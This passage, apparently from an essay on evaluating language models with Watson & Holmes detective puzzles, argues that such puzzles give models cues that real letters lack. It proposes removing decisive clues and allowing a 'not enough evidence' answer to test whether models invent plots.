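Models probably do better on fair puzzles than they would on ordinary documents. A player of Watson & Holmes knows that there is a hidden event, that the cards contain enough clues to find it, and which questions matter. Like the options in the motive tests, the questions show the model where to look. Someone reading a thousand real letters knows none of this. Most odd details in them mean nothing, the decisive letter may be missing, and there may have been no crime. Puzzles are harder in one respect, because their authors try to mislead the reader and most letter writers don't.

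The students had the same assurances as the models, so the comparison is still fair, but it doesn't show how often a model would infer a plot where none exists. Experimenters could test this by removing the cards that make a case solvable, such as those about the puncture wound and the strychnine, and allowing "there isn't enough evidence" as an answer. A model that reasons from the clues should then give that answer when asked how John Bont died.
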